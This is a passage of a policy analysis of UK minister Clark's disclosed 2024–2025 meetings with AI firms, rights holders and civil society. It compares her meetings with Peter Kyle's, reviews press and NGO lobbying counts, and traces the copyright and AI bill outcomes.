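Clark continued to meet companies about the Action Plan after its launch. On 30 January she met Nvidia about investment in the UK technology industry, and the design software company Autodesk about the plan. She discussed the plan with Amazon Web Services on 12 February, and the plan and the country's computing infrastructure with AMD on 13 February. On 27 March she met Google DeepMind about the plan and "collaboration", her only meeting with that company alone in 2025. She had no such meetings with OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft or Anthropic, although Kyle met all four.

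Many of the spring entries are about getting people to use AI. Clark discussed its use in government with the software company Salesforce on 24 March, and with the consultancies PwC and Accenture in April. All three sell services to public bodies. The stated purpose of the PwC meeting was to "explore potential collaborations to enhance AI adoption by the government", which could describe a policy discussion or a sales pitch. Attendees at a roundtable on small businesses on 8 April included Google, Dell and Sage.

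Data centres became more prominent in Clark's disclosed meetings from April. She visited SEGRO, a property company that develops sites for data centres, on 10 April, and met Fluidstack, which supplies computing power for AI, on 13 May. The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* had put infrastructure first among its commitments, and by early June ministers had opened applications for AI Growth Zones, as Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* records.

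Ten entries are dated 9 to 11 June, during London Tech Week, an annual industry event. Four concern AI infrastructure:

| Date | Organisation | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Equinix | Infrastructure strategy and AI Growth Zones |
| 9 June | Name missing, probably Google | Infrastructure strategy and AI Growth Zones |
| 10 June | CoreWeave, Nvidia, Intel, Cohere, Vantage and six others | Infrastructure and investment in computing power |
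| 11 June | Vantage | AI infrastructure |

The other six covered AI skills, drug companies, the spending review, a new master's course and the planned cyber security law. An eleventh meeting, the investor roundtable dated 9 May, probably took place in the same week. Its purpose was investment in AI start-ups, but its 18 attendees included Amazon Web Services, Equinix, CoreWeave and Vantage. If the date should be 9 June, Clark met Vantage on three consecutive days.

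Vantage, which builds and runs data centres, had already announced its UK investment in January, so Clark did not need to persuade it to invest. In a press release of 15 January, DSIT (2025) said it expected the company's data centres to support over 10,000 construction jobs and create over 1,500 permanent ones, but some of the investment was "subject to planning permission and agreed connection timelines". AI Growth Zones were supposed to help with both. Vantage had good reason to raise these problems with ministers, though the return does not show whether it did.

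On 24 June Clark met Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, about AI infrastructure. None of her seven infrastructure entries for the quarter mentions a council, an environmental group or an electricity network company. Kyle discussed energy with network companies and the regulator at the AI Energy Council, which he co-chaired with the energy secretary, but no environmental group appears on its attendance lists either.

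The AI bill does not appear in Clark's 2025 entries. The closest listed purposes are "AI governance", for a May meeting with the IT company Netcompany, and governance and innovation, for a February roundtable of technology associations from the G7 countries. Kyle, by contrast, discussed AI regulation with both Anthropic and Nvidia on 21 March.

### Jobs, children and public attitudes

Clark had fewer meetings about AI's effects on the public. On 15 May she and Kyle held a roundtable on AI and the labour market with 11 organisations. They included Google DeepMind, the consultancy McKinsey, the payments company Klarna and the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers. The TUC was the only union body. The Institute for the Future of Work, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tony Blair Institute also attended.

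The NSPCC, a children's charity, met Clark on 19 June to discuss protecting children from the risks of generative AI. No other organisation met her alone in 2025 with harm from generative AI as the stated subject.

The return for July to September has six entries for Clark, none of which includes a large AI developer. In the first five, she met the chair of the Local Government Association, the AI testing company Advai, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and a cyber-crime centre, and visited a research project at the Diamond Light Source laboratory.

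The last entry, for 21 July, is a roundtable on public attitudes to AI. Its 21 attendees included the TUC, Citizens Advice, Age UK, the consumer group Which?, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. On the same day, Kyle signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

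## Which organisations met Clark most, and how the access was judged

DSIT named techUK in seven of Clark's entries, more than any other organisation, and Google in six. Three other entries have no name, and if all three should read "Google", the company has the most, with nine. The table covers every organisation with at least three entries, plus OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Organisation | Sole meetings | Roundtables | Total |
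|---|---|---|---|
| techUK | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google, with DeepMind | 1 (+3 probable) | 5 | 6 (+3 probable) |
| Amazon | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Startup Coalition | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alliance for IP | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Darktrace | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tony Blair Institute | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Meta | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Vantage | 1 | 2 | 3 |
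| RELX | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| News Media Association | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trades Union Congress | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| CoreWeave | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 17 organisations with three or more entries, eight are technology companies and two are technology trade bodies. RELX could be classed as a technology company or a publisher. Only two are rights-holder bodies, because most other rights-holder bodies met Clark just twice, at the roundtables of September 2024 and February 2025.

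The difference between sole meetings and roundtables matters because a company gets much less of a minister's attention in a room of 19 organisations. Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute attended similar numbers of meetings, but Microsoft never met Clark alone and the institute did so three times. One of those, in May 2025, was about the institute's reorganisation. The institute relies on public money, so that meeting was closer to oversight than to lobbying.

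A few totals are probably too low. The Alliance for IP would have five meetings if the entry for the March 2025 roundtable had given an employer for its chief executive, Dan Guthrie. Clark also held a roundtable on a Tony Blair Institute report in February 2025, but the name column lists only a journalist. techUK very likely attended that month's roundtable of G7 technology associations, for which DSIT gave no names. But one of techUK's five sole meetings was with its Public Services Board, so several companies may have been present.

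The big companies still make up a small part of the record. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in 13 of the 111 entries, or 16 counting the blanks. Unions and campaigning charities had even less time alone with the minister. The TUC, Women's Aid, Sex Matters and the NSPCC each had one meeting with no other organisation present.

### Counting the copyright meetings

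Thirteen entries concern AI and copyright. Seven are meetings with the technology side, if RELX and Adobe are counted there, and five are with rights holders. The other is with Mumsnet, which fits best with the rights holders, making the split seven to six.

That lead depends on RELX, which had interests on both sides. Moving it to the other column reverses the result.

| What is counted | Technology side | Rights holders |
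|---|---|---|
| Entries | 7 | 6 |
| Entries, with RELX moved | 6 | 7 |
| Sole meetings | 5 | 3 |
| Sole meetings, with RELX moved | 4 | 4 |
| Different organisations named | 16 | 23 |
| Different organisations, with RELX moved | 15 | 24 |

Counting organisations favours the rights holders because their roundtables were larger and their sector has many separate trade bodies and collecting societies. The figure of 23 also leaves out the March 2025 roundtable, for which officials did not list the attendees' employers. Their likely employers would add seven more organisations, including News UK, the Financial Times and Channel 4. But many small bodies do not necessarily have more influence than a few large companies, and Clark met most of these bodies only in a group.

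The two sides differ more clearly in when they met Clark than in any of these totals. Before the government published its consultation on 17 December 2024, Clark had four copyright entries with rights holders, counting Mumsnet, and two with the technology side. From that day on, she had two with rights holders and five with the technology side. Rights holders therefore had more of the recorded meetings while the government was writing a proposal they opposed, and fewer once it was public. With only 13 entries, a couple of diary changes could have produced this pattern, but it does not suggest that Clark shut out the creative industries before the consultation was published.

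### Clark and Kyle compared

The leading AI developers dealt mainly with Kyle. His entries from July 2024 to July 2025 include seven meetings with Anthropic alone and six with OpenAI alone, while Clark had no such meetings with either company.

| Company | Clark's sole meetings | Kyle's sole meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6 |
| Amazon | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 1 | 5 |
| Google, with DeepMind | 1 (+3 probable) | 4 (+5 probable) |
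| Microsoft | 0 | 4 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 2 |

Kyle also met Anthropic and OpenAI at two larger meetings each. Some of the sole meetings were ceremonies where he signed a memorandum of understanding, a non-binding agreement to cooperate, with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI in July. Others were part of a series, such as the calls about the AI Opportunities Action Plan in the week before its launch.

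Even without those, the difference is large, which is not surprising. The government wanted Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's companies to invest in Britain and supply its public services, so the two men could expect to see a cabinet minister. Clark met developers that appear less often in the returns. She met Mistral once, while Kyle's returns list no meeting with the company, and she met Cohere two months before Kyle's introductory meeting with it.

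Kyle's entries are also more explicit about regulation, and not only for companies such as Anthropic and Nvidia. DSIT listed AI safety and regulation as the purpose of his October 2024 meeting with the Ada Lovelace Institute. But for anyone looking for private conversations between ministers and frontier developers about the AI bill, Kyle's meetings are a better place to start than Clark's.

### What the press counted

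Journalists and campaigners looked mostly at Kyle. The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) used the published returns for July to December 2024. It counted 28 meetings between Kyle and people representing or close to the technology sector, nearly 70% more than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. That figure excludes Clark's separate meetings, but the article does mention the August roundtable on AI regulation, which she attended.

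The article says that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each at five of the meetings and Meta at four. Those numbers look low, since Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each appear in six of Kyle's entries for the period if roundtables are counted. The comparison with Donelan is harder to check because the article does not say which months of her tenure it used. The count measures contact with the industry, and only some of that contact was lobbying on AI. A new minister has many introductory meetings, and the 28 include calls with social media platforms about false information during that summer's riots.

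DSIT replied that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector", which it said employed nearly two million people. A Labour source joked that Kyle was working 70% harder than his predecessors. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, also complained that the government listened to a handful of global firms but not to thousands of smaller ones. UKAI does not appear in Clark's disclosed meetings either.

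Kyle answered the article that July. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, he pleaded guilty to the "crime" of meeting technology companies, because "that is the job". He described 28 meetings in six months as about two a week, but the figure works out to about one. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* reported that he was at the event to announce an agreement with Google Cloud on replacing old government IT systems and training up to 100,000 public-sector workers.

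Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American companies in January to March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. The return also shows 15 sole meetings between Kyle and these companies, provided that two entries that leave the organisation blank but mention Google in their purpose were meetings with Google. Clark had three sole meetings with the same companies that quarter, plus the February copyright roundtable.

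Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* used a wider net. It counted 161 meetings in July to December 2024:

- 90 between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft
- 47 between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office
- 24 between ministers and techUK or the Startup Coalition

This total covers Labour's ministers generally, so it should include Clark's meetings. Six of her entries for those months involve at least one of the five companies, counting the probable Google meeting in September. If Democracy for Sale counted each company at a roundtable separately, she would account for 11 of the 90. Either share is small compared with her share of the trade-body figure, which is six or seven of the 24.

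The documents Democracy for Sale obtained through freedom of information requests are the more useful part of the investigation. The return lists Kyle's meeting with Google DeepMind on 24 July 2024 as an "introductory discussion" about AI opportunities and safety. According to the documents, Demis Hassabis agreed there to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's AI work, including legislation. Kyle also told Amazon Web Services in September that he "would advocate" for the company at the competition regulator, which was then investigating it. The regulator dropped one of its two investigations that month, but the documents don't show that Kyle caused this.

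DSIT again made no apology, said it would "always act in the public interest", and pointed to £44 billion of AI investment. That supports meeting investors, but it doesn't explain why a company should help check legislation that might bind it. Asking companies whether a rule would work is, however, a normal part of drafting one. No similar record has emerged for Clark.

### Data centres and the missing environmental groups

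Criticism in 2026 turned to data centres. In October, Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) argued that the government was going ahead with AI Growth Zones without a national public consultation while businesses dominated access to ministers and senior officials. The research used 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies and covered July 2024 to June 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026) summarises the results from the Guardian's story of 27 October. Ministers and the most senior civil servants who worked on the policy met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. Barber (2026), in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*, also cited the research's finding that 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres were with businesses or trade associations.

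The period includes Clark's whole time in office, and AI Growth Zones were part of her brief, so these figures should include her meetings. Her meetings fit the pattern, as her seven infrastructure entries for April to June 2025 list only businesses, 15 in total. The blank entry is probably for Google.

Spotlight on Corruption also said that the few meetings with civil society came days before the policy's launch, too late for "meaningful input". This may well refer to Clark's meetings with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Demos and the TUC on 9 and 10 January 2025, since the Action Plan of 13 January announced the zones. If so, Clark was the only minister who consulted such groups.

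The government replied that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them" and that it welcomed environmental groups' views. Neither point explains why those groups got no meetings. The research concentrated on ministers and the top two grades of the civil service, so it may have missed meetings between environmental groups and more junior officials, who do much of the detailed work.

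Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related lobbying contacts in 2022 and about eleven times as many in 2025. The figures cover Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament as well as UK ministers, so Clark's meetings are only part of the total. Starting in 2022 also makes the rise look steeper, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November and few ministers had much reason to discuss AI before then.

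### What ministers told Parliament

MPs and peers tried to get the numbers from ministers, with little success. On 27 February 2025, two days after the copyright consultation closed, a peer asked about ministers' meetings in the House of Lords. Maggie Jones replied that the information would be "published in the normal way", and said that Clark and Bryant had been "extremely active" in meeting both sectors (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When Clark answered a similar question about Kyle on 4 April, she too referred the MP to the returns.

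Vallance was the only minister to give figures, and they covered officials' meetings. He first gave his monthly table on 13 March 2025, in reply to a peer who had asked about ministers' meetings (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Officials had 52 meetings with the creative industries from July 2024 to the end of February 2025.

The totals for AI companies are less certain. The table has separate columns for meetings with the creative industries, with AI companies and with both, but the online copy has only two figures for each month from July to September 2024. If the second figure is for AI companies, they had 39 meetings alone and 17 jointly with the creative industries. If it is for joint meetings, the totals are 34 and 22. The creative industries had the most meetings in either case.

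It is also unclear which departments the table covers. On 13 March Vallance described the figures as DSIT's, including the Intellectual Property Office. Four days later, he gave another peer identical figures and said they also covered the culture department. Both descriptions can be complete only if the culture department held no such meetings without DSIT, which is hard to believe of the department responsible for the creative industries.

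Still, the table is the best evidence for the government's defence that it listened to both sides, with more than 100 meetings in eight months.

### What happened to the policies

In December 2024 the technology side got the proposal it found most acceptable, but that proposal did not quickly become law. By May 2025, ministers had drawn up concessions after protests from artists including Elton John and Paul McCartney, according to The Guardian. In October, after Clark had left, Lisa Nandy told MPs of the copyright plans that "if it does not work for creatives, it will not work for us" (Westminster Brief).

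In November 2025, eleven months after the consultation opened, Liz Lloyd, a DSIT minister, told the Lords that the government was still considering the responses. The government published a progress statement on 15 December. The following month, the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, said talks with both sectors were continuing, with an economic impact assessment due by 18 March 2026 (Westminster Brief). The government had still not introduced the exception more than a year after naming it as its preferred option.

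That history is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that access determined policy. AI companies had far more meetings with Kyle than they needed to make their case, and the exception stalled anyway. The rights holders achieved more through the House of Lords, the press and famous musicians than through their meetings with Clark before the consultation. The government did, however, keep a duty to disclose training data, which the companies opposed, out of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

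The AI bill fits the claim better, because the government had not introduced it when Clark left office, and the delay suited any developer that wanted to avoid binding rules. But the government had other reasons to wait, including its hopes for growth and a technology-focused trade deal with the United States. Kyle's entries do not show whether Anthropic or Nvidia asked him to delay the bill.
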